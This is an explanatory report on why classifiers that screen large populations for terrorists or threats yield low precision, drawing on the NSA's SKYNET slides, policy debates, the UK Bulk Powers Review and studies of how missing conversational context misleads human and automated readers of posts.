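In this example the classifier flags 1 per cent of harmless students (the false positive rate) and overlooks 10 per cent of plotters (the miss rate). Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the category, so it measures how far an officer can trust a flag.

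Precision follows from the other three figures. Call the number of people screened N, the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false positive rate f. Then

right flags = N × b × (1 − m)

wrong flags = N × (1 − b) × f

Precision is the number of right flags divided by all flags. N cancels out, which leaves

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

For the students, the precision is 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.009999), or 0.9 per cent. Screening ten times as many similar students would leave the precision unchanged but produce ten times as many wrong flags.

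At a precision of one half, a flagged student is as likely to be harmless as not. To reach that precision, the agency needs f to equal b(1 − m) / (1 − b). In the example that is 0.009 per cent, or about one harmless student flagged in every 11,000.

The table shows how precision changes with the base rate and the false positive rate when the classifier finds 90 per cent of its targets.

| Real targets in the screened population | 1% false positives | 0.1% false positives | 0.01% false positives |
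|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A vendor can truthfully describe the student classifier as "99 per cent accurate", because accuracy counts all correct judgements, including correct decisions not to flag harmless students. But a program that flagged nobody would be 99.99 per cent accurate. Some writers also use "false positive rate" for the share of flags that are wrong. In this example the false positive rate is 1 per cent and the share of wrong flags is 99 per cent, so it is worth checking which one a published figure refers to.

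### The NSA's search for couriers

The NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a slide presentation that Edward Snowden leaked, contains error figures that are unusually detailed for an intelligence agency. The slides describe only mobile-phone metadata from Pakistan, although Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* lists social media activity among the inputs.

The NSA's analysts were looking for couriers who worked for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They knew of a handful and looked for strangers whose phones "behave similarly", instead of tracing calls outwards from known suspects. They scanned about 55 million selectors (identifiers such as phone numbers) that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. For each selector, they calculated 80 features of calling and travel, including how many mobile-phone cells it had used.

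The analysts had seven known courier pairs for training and testing. Each pair was a phone number and a SIM card's identity number. They also drew 100,000 selectors at random and assumed that none was a target. They set aside one courier pair at a time, trained a random forest to tell the other six from ordinary Pakistanis, and checked whether it could find the one they had set aside.

At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the random selectors, a figure the NSA calls the false alarm rate. A simpler method, which compared each phone with the average courier, had wrongly flagged 20 or 43 per cent, depending on the features. The analysts then added more training examples and cut the forest's false alarm rate to 0.008 per cent, while still missing half of the couriers.

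Few classifiers of any kind do that well. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, say that 0.008 per cent would be exceptionally good for a spam filter. But across 55 million selectors, a rate of 0.18 per cent gives 99,000 false alarms, and 0.008 per cent gives 4,400. The slides give no estimate of the actual number of couriers, so the table uses two guesses.

| False alarm rate | False alarms | Precision with 100 real couriers | Precision with 1,000 real couriers |
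|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 0.008% | 4,400 | 1.1% | 10% |

At the lower rate, half of the flags would have been right only if there had been about 8,800 al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan. These figures count selectors, and some people use several phones or SIM cards, so the number of people wrongly flagged would be somewhat smaller.

The analysts also ran the forest on all 55 million selectors. Of the 500 highest-scoring selectors, 21 were "tasked", meaning that the NSA was already targeting them. A random choice of 500 would have included 0.64 tasked selectors on average. The analysts concluded that they were "on the right track".

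One slide concerns Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA claimed that, among selectors that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score was probably his. Some later accounts, including Hosni and Vulpiani's, broaden this to the highest score of all. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, without giving evidence for either, and adds that he works for Al Jazeera.

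Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden twice and, as Nextgov notes, often travelled to conflict areas to report. Hosni and Vulpiani point out that he was therefore "linked" to al-Qaeda in one sense, and a classifier probably cannot distinguish that kind of link from membership. A reporter who covers an armed group may visit the same towns as its couriers. If the 80 features record only movements and calls, adding more phones to the data will not help distinguish reporters from couriers.

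### How far to trust 0.008 per cent

Seven courier pairs are too few to establish a miss rate. Half of seven is not a whole number, so the threshold must have been close to the score of the fourth-highest-scoring courier. If the forest found four of the seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share it would find among all couriers runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. With 1,000 real couriers and 4,400 false alarms, precision could be anywhere from 4 to 17 per cent.

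That calculation treats the seven as a random sample, but they were couriers the NSA already knew about, and couriers it had never noticed may have behaved differently. Several pairs may also have belonged to one network, or even to one man who changed SIM cards. In that case, finding one pair after training on the others would have been easy.

The false alarm rate comes from a larger sample, but 0.008 per cent of 100,000 is only eight selectors. Because of sampling error alone, the true number of false alarms among 55 million could be anywhere between about 1,900 and 8,700. The assumption that all the random selectors were innocent matters much less. Even if Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a random sample of 100,000 selectors would contain about two of them, and counting any it flagged as false alarms would make the program look only slightly worse than it was.

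The choice of comparison group matters more. In early experiments with the simpler method, the NSA found that it could keep both kinds of error between 10 and 20 per cent. Performance became "much worse" when the analysts compared the couriers' phones only with phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. An agency may therefore learn little about one population from an error rate measured on another.

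Patrick Ball, the director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, said in remarks quoted by Nextgov that if the NSA used the same records to train and test the program, the agency's assessment was "completely bullshit". This criticism does not apply to the seven couriers, because the analysts held each pair out of training before testing on it. It may apply to the random selectors, because the slides show that the analysts used 100,000 in training and 100,000 in testing, but not whether these were different ones. A random forest can nearly memorise its training examples, so reusing them in testing would make false alarms look rarer than they would be among new phones.

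Ball was milder when he spoke to SC Magazine. He called the random forest a good algorithm, but said the training data was insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

The fall from 0.18 to 0.008 per cent is also doubtful because of the source of the additional labels. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier" and an office code, took the phone numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A report containing the word "courier" may not identify the owner of every number in it as a courier. The analysts also selected these examples for their travel patterns, then used them to train the program to recognise couriers by travel patterns. The results got slightly worse after the change on another NSA measure, which reflects how high the known couriers ranked.

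The 21 tasked selectors are weaker evidence than they seem, too. The program picked selectors the agency already suspected about 33 times as often as chance would predict, but this does not show that the 21 were couriers. If 0.64 in 500 was the typical share across all 55 million selectors, the NSA was already targeting about 70,000 of them, far more than any plausible number of couriers. The test also cannot detect mistakes the agency had already made. If the agency had wrongly listed a journalist, picking the journalist again would count as a success.

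SKYNET did detect some real pattern. Couriers travel more than most people, and the program put 21 existing targets in its top 500. But the evidence does not establish that it was detecting couriers, or that its error rate would have been as low outside the test.

### Whether anyone died because of a score

The public argument over SKYNET began in February 2016, when *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (Grothoff and Porup, 2016) connected the slides to American drone strikes in Pakistan. The article opened by quoting a former director of both the CIA and the NSA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata."

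The slides describe an experiment, end with "preliminary results" and contain nothing about strikes, so they do not show that the United States killed anyone based on a score. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* makes the same point and adds that the NSA may since have refined or abandoned the method. Jim Treinen, a vice president at the security company ProtectWise, told SC Magazine that the algorithm probably had an advisory role and that he would expect, "or at least I would hope", that human analysts made the final decisions.

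The simplest version of the accusation, that the United States attacked everyone who scored above the threshold, cannot be true. That threshold produced 99,000 false alarms, while Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* puts the number of people killed by drone strikes since 2004 at between 2,500 and 4,000. A high score could still have helped to put someone on a list from which officials later chose targets, and the public record neither confirms this nor rules it out.

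### Too few attacks to learn from

The objection to this kind of search is older than SKYNET. Jeff Jonas, then a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made it in a 2006 paper for Cato, *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*. They supported using data analysis to follow links from a known suspect to other people, but argued that searching everyone's data for a pattern could not find terrorists.

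Their first reason was a lack of examples. Card companies can model fraud because they see many thousands of cases a year, but a country might suffer one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, each planned differently. An agency that instead treats anything unusual as suspicious will flag many harmless people, since nearly everyone is unusual in some way, and can miss terrorists who act normally.

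Jonas and Harper's other reason was the base rate, which they explained with a medical test. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects 99 per cent of cases but wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy people. Testing 300 million Americans would find 297,000 patients and send nearly three million healthy people for a biopsy. In counterterrorism, they thought the worst effect would be wasted effort, because investigators chasing false leads would have less time for real ones.

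Jonas and Harper also describe a real search, run shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 by Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint. He searched American records for people with characteristics he thought might suggest ties to terrorists, including ethnicity and religion. He then listed the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of the 19 hijackers were on the list. Jonas and Harper call this a false positive rate of more than 99 per cent, but in the terms used here it is a precision of 0.4 per cent. The false positive rate was only 0.0004 per cent, or 1,195 wrong names among about 300 million Americans. Their stronger point is that Asher already knew who had carried out the attacks and how, so nobody could have chosen his search terms with the same confidence beforehand.

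Jonas and Harper's alternative was to pursue known suspects harder. Before the September 11 attacks, the CIA and FBI already had reason to look for two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar. Al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory under his own name, and both men shared addresses and other records with several other hijackers. The FBI assigned the search for al-Mihdhar to a single agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead, and gave him 30 days to open the case. Jonas and Harper admit that this is also hindsight, but the FBI was starting with two names rather than 300 million.

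Verhelst and colleagues restate the shortage of examples as three known problems in machine learning.

Class imbalance means that one category in the training data vastly outnumbers the other. Developers often respond by training and testing on equal numbers of each, as with the 2018 jihadist hate-speech detector. In those tests, 81 per cent of the tweets it flagged were hateful. If the error rates stayed the same but only one tweet in every 1,000 were hateful, 0.4 per cent of the flagged tweets would be hateful.

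A classifier needs more examples as the number of features grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Terrorists leave varied traces, so an agency has to measure many things about each person to catch them. Just 80 yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million billion billion ways, and the NSA had seven examples. Watchlists would not make up the shortage because they contain many false positives.

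Spurious correlations are patterns that arise by chance. Verhelst and colleagues give the example of a link between terrorism and shoe size. Such patterns can easily arise among the features SKYNET used. If a feature has nothing to do with being a courier, the chance that all seven couriers fall on the same side of its median is one in 64. Among 80 independent features of this kind, at least one would be expected to separate the couriers from half of the population by chance. Testing on couriers held out of the training data gives some protection, since a meaningless pattern is unlikely to pick out the held-out courier, but seven tests do not give much.

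An agency can check a random sample of the people such a program flags before acting on any of them, so Verhelst and colleagues go too far when they write that nobody can estimate in advance how it will perform in the real world. Finding out how many real threats the program missed is much harder.

### Using a classifier as a first sift

At a US Senate judiciary committee hearing on data mining on 10 January 2007, Harper (2007) repeated that false positives would expose law-abiding Americans to investigation. Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security, replied in detail in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (Taipale, 2007). He accepted the arithmetic, calculating that a classifier with 99.9 per cent accuracy, searching 300 million Americans for 3,000 terrorists, would flag 2,997 of the terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he objected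 that no sensible agency would run a single classifier over the whole country and then act on the result.

Taipale proposed searching in stages instead. An agency would start with a group in which targets were more common than in the general population, and screen it with a classifier that takes few resources to run. Only the people it flagged would get a more accurate and more intrusive check. Investigators could then follow the contacts of confirmed targets to find targets the earlier stages had missed.

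In the student example, suppose that a second check also finds 90 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless students. If the agency applies it to the 15,000 or so students flagged by the first check, about 122 plotters and 150 harmless students remain flagged. Precision rises from 0.9 per cent to 45 per cent, but the agency now misses 19 per cent of the plotters instead of 10 per cent.

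This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both programs analyse the same posts and misclassify the same jokes, the second will confirm many of the first's errors. If it upheld half of the wrong flags, about 7,500 students would still be wrongly flagged and precision would be only 1.6 per cent. A useful second stage therefore needs new information, such as travel records or an interview. Taipale cited research on model systems in which staged searches greatly reduced false positives, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether real systems could reduce them to an acceptable level.

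He also had an answer to the lack of examples. Attacks are rare, but preparations for them, such as identity theft, money transfers and buying weapons, are less rare, so an agency can train a separate classifier on each with more data. But even when these classifiers identify the activity correctly, they can flag the wrong person, because most people who commit identity theft or send money abroad are not planning an attack.

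Taipale judged a classifier by its "lift", which is how much more common targets are among the people it flags than in the whole population. In the student example, flagged students are about 90 times as likely as the average student to be plotters. If an officer needs 20 minutes to read a file, reading every flagged file takes about 5,000 hours, or a year's work for three officers. Reading all 1.5 million files would take 300 officers a year. An agency with a duty to look for the 150 plotters would reasonably prefer the classifier to a random search, despite its precision of 0.9 per cent.

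Jonas had accepted something close to this. In a March 2006 blog post that Taipale quotes, he wrote that data mining could be "quite useful" for deciding which of hundreds of thousands of people with expired visas to investigate first. Both sides agreed that a score might help an agency decide whom to investigate first, but they disagreed about whether the agency should treat everyone as a candidate for investigation.

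### The Bulk Powers Review

The most thorough official case for sifting large collections of data is a British review, Anderson (2016). *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* examined four powers that MI5, MI6 and GCHQ used to collect data in bulk: intercepting communications, obtaining phone records, acquiring large personal datasets and hacking computers. David Anderson, a barrister who was then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, and a security-cleared team studied some 60 cases, read internal documents and questioned about 85 intelligence officials. Many of the searches used rules that analysts had written, not machine learning, but the review is still relevant because it examines what happens when an agency starts with data about a great many innocent people.

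According to Anderson, GCHQ filtered intercepted traffic in stages. Its systems discarded much of the traffic, then applied searches that combined three or four criteria to reduce false positives. Analysts chose which of the remaining items to open, and never looked at the vast majority of what GCHQ had collected.

In 2004 and 2005, MI5 searched for a possible suicide attacker. It knew that he was British, his approximate age and something about his previous travel. The travel information gave 27,000 candidates. Biographical and travel datasets cut these to 3,000, further travel data to 40, and passport data to one. MI5 then corroborated the match by other methods before disrupting his activities. The search used new information at each stage, as Taipale recommended. It also began with intelligence that a particular man existed, which fits Jonas and Harper's advice to start from a lead.

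Another case is closer to a pattern search. In 2009, after the police had broken up a terrorist cell in Britain, GCHQ searched communications data for behaviour that suggested someone was preparing an attack. It found an email address that led to a second cell. Anderson wrote that the agencies would not otherwise have discovered its members, and that they averted "a very real threat of a mass casualty attack". This is good evidence that pattern searches can help. But the analysts were investigating the possible overseas links of a known cell, which made a real threat far more likely than in a search of the general public.

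The review also describes a case in which MI5 put someone under intrusive surveillance before concluding that they were no threat. In 2014 MI5 heard that an unnamed member of al-Qaeda was helping suicide bombers in Britain. It had one identifying detail and used bulk datasets to find a strong candidate. Less intrusive checks did not settle the matter, so MI5 used more intrusive ones, which ruled the person out.

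Anderson concluded that the agencies had proved the operational case for three of the powers, and that the case for bulk hacking, which they had not yet used, was distinct but unproven. He found that alternatives were often slower, more dangerous or more intrusive. His terms of reference excluded the question of whether the powers were proportionate or desirable. Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, objected that he had not tested whether the powers were necessary. Anderson did ask in each case whether other methods would have worked, but he avoided the word "necessary" in his conclusions because it might imply a judgement on proportionality.

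The review has a more serious gap on precision. The agencies supplied the case studies, and nearly all of them are successes. They show that bulk data has helped to stop attacks, but not how many innocent people analysts examined for each attack stopped. Anderson could not fill this gap from other records, because the agencies made "little attempt" to measure how often bulk interception failed. Managers told him that when one search did not give an answer, analysts ran more until something did. He had the impression that the agencies thought the value of bulk interception was too obvious to need measuring.

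### When the base-rate argument fails

When targets are more common, a smaller share of the people flagged are flagged wrongly. If one person in ten belongs to the category, a false positive rate of 1 per cent gives a precision of 91 per cent. An agency can sometimes raise the proportion of targets by screening a narrower group. After terrorist attacks in France, GCHQ sorted through about 1,600 phone numbers, email addresses and other leads, all of which had already come to the agencies' attention. Treating these leads as a random sample of the population would badly understate the precision.

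Low precision also matters less when the follow-up check is quick, reliable and harmless. French tax officials, for instance, can close a mistaken file after checking bank records. But a check that takes an agency 20 minutes can still harm the person concerned, who may miss the start of a university term while waiting for an officer to read the file. If a flag leads directly to a raid or a refused visa, then at a precision of 0.9 per cent nearly all the people harmed have done nothing wrong.

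The argument fails in another way when an agency is looking for an opinion, because opinions are often common. Suppose that 10 per cent of the 1.5 million students have criticised American foreign policy online, and that the agency uses the same classifier to find them. It will flag 135,000 of them correctly and 13,500 other students by mistake. Its precision is high, at 91 per cent, so an objection based only on false positives would have little force, even though a more accurate classifier would identify more students for what they think.

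An agency cannot count a classifier's errors without an agreed correct answer, and categories as vague as "hostile attitudes" may not have one. Two consular officers, for example, may disagree about whether a sarcastic post about the United States is hostile.

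## What goes wrong when a message is read without its context?

A sarcastic post is usually easy to understand for someone who knows its author and has read the message it answers. A classifier that receives only the words is working with decontextualised input, which lacks the conversation, speaker, audience or circumstances that determine the meaning. Officers can also lack this context, as when ICE staff received screenshots of flagged posts without the surrounding conversation. According to *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), most systems that look for hate speech or abuse still classify one comment at a time.

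### What may be missing

The missing context is often the previous message. In *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) give the example of "Keep the hell out", which a moderator would probably treat as abuse without seeing the post before it, which asked for the title of a "hell out" movie.

Whether a message is a threat can depend on who sends it and who receives it. Chen, Beland and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media*, did not count an ordinary user's post that the United States should invade Canada and kill everyone as a threat, because that user cannot send the army. They could have counted the same post as a threat if the president had written it. "You're dead on Saturday" is banter when an amateur footballer sends it to the opposing team, but frightening when a man sends it to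 his former wife.

What counts as misinformation changes over time. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory, but in early 2021 fact-checkers began to treat it as an open question. A classifier trained on judgments from 2020 would continue to label the claim as misinformation. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) reports that during this controversy Facebook automatically mislabelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, and later corrected the label.

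An image can settle what a caption means. "We're lighting up the square tonight" can look like a threat on its own, but not above a photograph of Christmas decorations. Quotations mislead classifiers because the alarming words belong to somebody else. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026) points out that the word "threat" also appears in sentences that report or condemn one. In *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024), human annotators labelling recorded speech also had persistent difficulty telling a speaker's own abuse from a passage read aloud, even when the passage came from the Bible.

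Irony reverses a message's literal meaning. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, cite a tweet that calls "those damn victims" the worst. Read alone, the tweet looks cruel, but it was a reply to news that a university trustee was running out of sympathy for the victims of Jerry Sandusky, a convicted child abuser. The writer was mocking the trustee.

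### Contextual integrity and context collapse

The philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum set out the theory of contextual integrity in a 2004 article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*. It holds that every setting, such as a clinic or a friendship, has norms about who may pass on what, to whom and on what terms, and that information flows properly when it follows them. A patient can properly tell a doctor about a depression, but the doctor breaks the clinic's norms by telling the patient's employer, even though the information is the same and may be accurate. On this view, an agency cannot justify collecting a post just because it was public, since the norms that let a stranger read it in passing may not let a government keep it on file for years.

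Offline, people speak differently to their friends, their parents and their boss. On a public account, all of these people may read the same sentence, which is known as context collapse. The writer therefore has to imagine an audience and can easily imagine the wrong one. *I Tweet Honestly, I Tweet Passionately*, a 2011 article by Alice Marwick and danah boyd, examined this problem among Twitter users. Some of them coped by aiming posts at particular readers or by keeping certain subjects to themselves.

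Context collapse and violations of contextual integrity can occur separately. An officer who obtains messages from a private support group for depression may understand every word and still violate contextual integrity. An aunt who takes her nephew's public joke literally misreads it because of context collapse, but nobody has passed information to her improperly.

### Labelling the same posts twice

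Researchers measure the effect of missing context by having people label the same posts with and without it. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers judge whether 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were "toxic", meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away. One group saw each comment alone, and a separate group also saw the comment before it and the discussion's title. The two groups' labels differed for 13 comments.

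Xenos and colleagues did the same with 10,000 random comments from news sites, showing the second group the previous post. Menini and colleagues used 8,018 tweets that had at least one earlier tweet in the thread. Annotators called 18 per cent of them abusive without context and 10 per cent with it. Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021) later counted 1,070 changed labels in that data in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*.

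For *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), Yu, Blanco and Hong collected 6,846 pairs of Reddit comments by searching for hate words. Annotators labeled the second comment in each pair as hate, neutral, or "counter-hate", meaning an objection to someone else's hate.

| Experiment | Posts | Labels that changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 random Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 9 became toxic, 4 stopped being toxic |
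| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 random news comments | 5.3% | mostly towards less toxic |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets with earlier tweets | 13% | 81% of changes towards not abusive |
| Yu and colleagues | 6,846 Reddit pairs found through hate words | 38.3% | both ways |

In the two random samples, context changed about one label in 20. This is good evidence that some posts can be judged alone. Most comments are plainly harmless, and reading the previous one doesn't change that. The Reddit figure is much higher partly because that study used three labels, which leaves more room for change, but searching for hate words to select comments probably contributed too. Xenos and colleagues showed that selection can have this effect. They trained a program to predict which comments depended on context, and the 250 it picked included clearly more context-dependent comments than 250 chosen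 at random.

An agency needs a different figure, the share of apparent abuse that turns out not to be abuse. On Wikipedia, annotators without context called 11 comments toxic, and four of those lost the label when others saw the context. Among the tweets, the published totals imply that about 870 of the 1,472 apparently abusive ones lost it, or 59 per cent. For the Reddit comments, the share of apparent hate that context overturned works out at about 36 per cent. (The article's text reads its table of changes in the opposite direction, but only the reading used here fits its totals for each label.)

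Missing context explains only some of these changes, because people also make mistakes and disagree. In *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, one author reviewed the 1,070 changed tweets and judged that context had been needed in 55 per cent of them. The same reviewer found that annotators had been wrong in one of the two rounds in 31 per cent, and that the remaining 14 per cent were unclear with or without context. If the 55 per cent applies equally to the tweets that lost their label, context reversed the judgement on about a third of the tweets that had first seemed abusive. That estimate relies on one person's reading, but it is more cautious than 59 per cent.

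Menini and colleagues also found that when annotators could read the earlier tweets in a thread, they labelled 12 per cent of tweets with one earlier tweet as abusive, and 6 per cent of those with more than five. A similar gap had appeared when annotators saw the tweets without any context, at 20 per cent and 14 per cent, so the difference doesn't show that more context clears more people.

Their data shows that readers rely on swearing as a sign of abuse when they have only the words. The correlation between swearing and the label "abusive" was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Friends swear at each other, and an annotator who can see that two people are friends stops treating the swearing as evidence.

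### More context, and little improvement in the software

Giving a classifier the previous message has helped less than these results might suggest. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several ways of doing so and found no improvement. However, only 210 of their 20,000 labelled comments were toxic, and even fewer can have depended on context, so the classifiers had few useful examples to learn from. Yu and colleagues found a small gain, with their best classifier reaching an F1 score of 0.64 with the earlier comment and 0.61 without it. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of real cases found.

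*Context Matters* (Alharthi, Alharthi and colleagues, 2025) reports larger gains from the text of the post being answered, and none from details of the accounts involved. But Google's Perspective, a program that scores toxicity, labelled the data, so the test partly measured whether one program could predict another's labels.

Menini and colleagues' best classifier scored 0.89 on single tweets and at most 0.77 when it received the thread, but the correct answers also changed between the two tests. In the first they came from people who had seen only the tweet, and in the second from people who had read the thread. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites the lower score as proof that adding a lot of context carelessly can do more harm than good. Because the answers changed, the score doesn't quite prove that. A program can match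 the answers of people who saw only the tweet fairly well by looking for swear words, so the lower score suggests that the real task is harder than the usual tests make it look.

Context can also make a large language model's errors worse. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) found that one model tended to overstate the toxicity of comments deeper in a thread, and that this tendency grew when the model was given the previous comment.

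A few neighbouring messages may not be enough for people to understand a message either. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) picked 100 deliberately difficult messages from chat groups linked to cybercrime. Three graduate students tried to explain each one, and other students compared their explanations with an agreed reference. The three got an average of 2.7 right from the message alone, and 5.3 when they also saw the 20 messages before and the 20 after. When they could search the whole channel, the web and dictionaries, and ask a language model, they got 62.7. That last figure is somewhat inflated because the same three students wrote the reference explanations after finishing their searches, but the two low scores are still striking. In one message, "djs" meant David Jones, an Australian department store, and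 nothing in the nearby chat explained it.

The students were also about as confident in their wrong explanations, which they rated 76 out of 100 on average, as in their correct ones, which they rated 79. An analyst's confidence may therefore be a poor guide to whether they have understood a slang term.

### When readers know the speaker and still disagree

The speaker's identity matters especially for slurs that members of a group have reclaimed and use among themselves. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 annotators from the communities concerned whether they would report each of 300 posts containing such slurs if its author belonged to the group, and if the author did not. In both cases, the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the annotators'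 answers for outsiders, so it tended to score members' posts as if outsiders had written them.

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), a larger test, compared how the targets of insults and outsiders judged 6,822 posts. The two groups disagreed on 27.5 per cent of the posts, and outsiders more often called them toxic. Adding surrounding comments raised the number of toxic labels for posts about Muslims, women and Black people and lowered it for the other groups. The posts were synthetic and a language model wrote the comments, so this is weaker evidence about real conversations than the experiments on Reddit and Twitter.

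### Apparent threats in Chicago

Between 2016 and 2018 Desmond Patton, a social work researcher then at Columbia University, published studies of posts closer to what agencies look for. His team started with the Twitter account of Gakirah Barnes, a young woman in Chicago who described herself as a gang member and died in April 2014. Outsiders could not reliably interpret the tweets, so the team hired two young Chicagoans as research assistants. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016) describes how the assistants explained unfamiliar terms while the team looked at who was writing and what event had set off an exchange. The team found that threatening posts often followed posts mourning someone who had been shot.

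Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018), in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, found through statistical analysis that aggressive tweets increased in the two days after an expression of loss. Someone who reads only a threatening tweet can therefore miss a bereavement mentioned in the previous two days of posts. The threat may still be real, because online insults can lead to retaliation in the street. But someone who has read the earlier posts might respond differently, for example by sending an outreach worker who knows the family.

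A later study shows how unreliable a single reading of aggression can be. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) collected 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users. Two trained social work students and two local people from violence prevention programmes labelled each tweet, and a further annotator broke ties between the students. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 tweets, but a majority saw it in only 185 (40 per cent). For expressions of loss, the figure was 78 per cent. If an agency had flagged every tweet that any one reader considered aggressive, most of the flagged tweets would have been ones that a majority did not consider aggressive.

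Local knowledge also changed how the team read photographs. The computer scientists were puzzled by pictures of people holding handguns by an extended ammunition clip, until they learned that the clip was a status symbol in this community and the people were showing it off.

Outsiders can misread even posts about the dead. Chicago residents interviewed for *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* said they mourned on Twitter to show love and commitment to family, friends and neighbours, and that they noticed who joined in. A classifier that treated a tribute to a dead gang member as a sign of gang membership would therefore flag grieving neighbours.

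One of the better results for software also comes from Patton's field. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) found that the emotions and subjects of a user's recent posts helped a classifier recognise aggression and loss. The researchers intended the method for outreach workers and wanted to test it on other gangs before relying on it, since language and local references vary between gangs. The researchers in the photograph study did not publish the tweets they studied, because that could have exposed young people to more surveillance and prosecution.

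### Three posts that officials misread

In January 2010, snow closed Robin Hood Airport near Doncaster, in England. Paul Chambers, who was due to fly from there to Northern Ireland, tweeted that the airport had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, otherwise "I'm blowing the airport sky high!!" About 600 people followed him, and none of them is known to have raised an alarm. Five days later, an off-duty airport manager found the tweet while searching for mentions of the airport. The manager's superior judged the threat not credible but passed it to the airport police, as procedure required. They referred it to the local police, who arrested Chambers at work. He was convicted of sending a menacing message and lost his job. The High Court did not quash the conviction until July 2012.

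In this case, a manual search found the tweet, and people made every decision without a classifier. They had some context, since the superior had noticed that Chambers gave his name and had a flight booked. But the procedure had no step at which someone could decide the tweet was a joke and end the process.

Two years later, US border officers misread slang and a quotation in Leigh Van Bryan's tweets. Before a holiday in Los Angeles, he tweeted to a friend that he was going to "destroy America", meaning party there. In another tweet he joked about digging up Marilyn Monroe, a line from the cartoon *Family Guy*. Officers stopped him and his travelling companion, Emily Bunting, at Los Angeles airport in January 2012, questioned them, held them overnight and sent them home. Public accounts don't establish whether software, a tip or an officer's own search brought up the tweets. In any case,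 officers made the final mistake, because they sent him home after he had explained what he meant.

The third case began with a software error. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported in October 2017 that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank over a Facebook post. He had posted a picture of himself beside a bulldozer at work, with an Arabic caption meaning "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned the caption into "attack them" in Hebrew, and attackers had used bulldozers as weapons before. No Arabic-speaking officer read the original until after the arrest. The police released him within hours.

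These cases became public because officials told each man which post had caused the trouble. A traveller turned back because of an unexplained score would have no such story to tell, so known cases probably understate software's role.

### From insults to threats

ICE has said that its searches for threats against staff start from "threat-based keywords", so its contractors see only posts that already contain something alarming, not a random sample. These posts are more like the Reddit comments, where context changed 38 per cent of labels, than the random news comments, where it changed 5 per cent. The exact percentages may not apply here, since none of the paired experiments involved labelling posts as threats.

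Whether a remark is insulting depends largely on how people take it, so a majority vote is a reasonable way to settle the label. But a vote can't settle whether Paul Chambers was going to bomb an airport, because that depends on what he intended and was able to do, and the thread may contain no evidence of either.

Even trained readers find threats hard to label. Chen and colleagues had three coders judge each of 30,000 posts from Reddit, the microblogging site Parler and a forum for "incels", men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. A majority labelled 243 posts violent, and the coders disagreed about 676. Some disagreements were over satire, hypothetical statements, and metaphors such as "destroying" an opponent in a debate. The coders did not repeat the labelling with added context, so the study doesn't show whether context would change the labels. The 2026 study of grievances,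 which comes closer to professional threat assessment, doesn't show this either, because its annotators saw each text alone.

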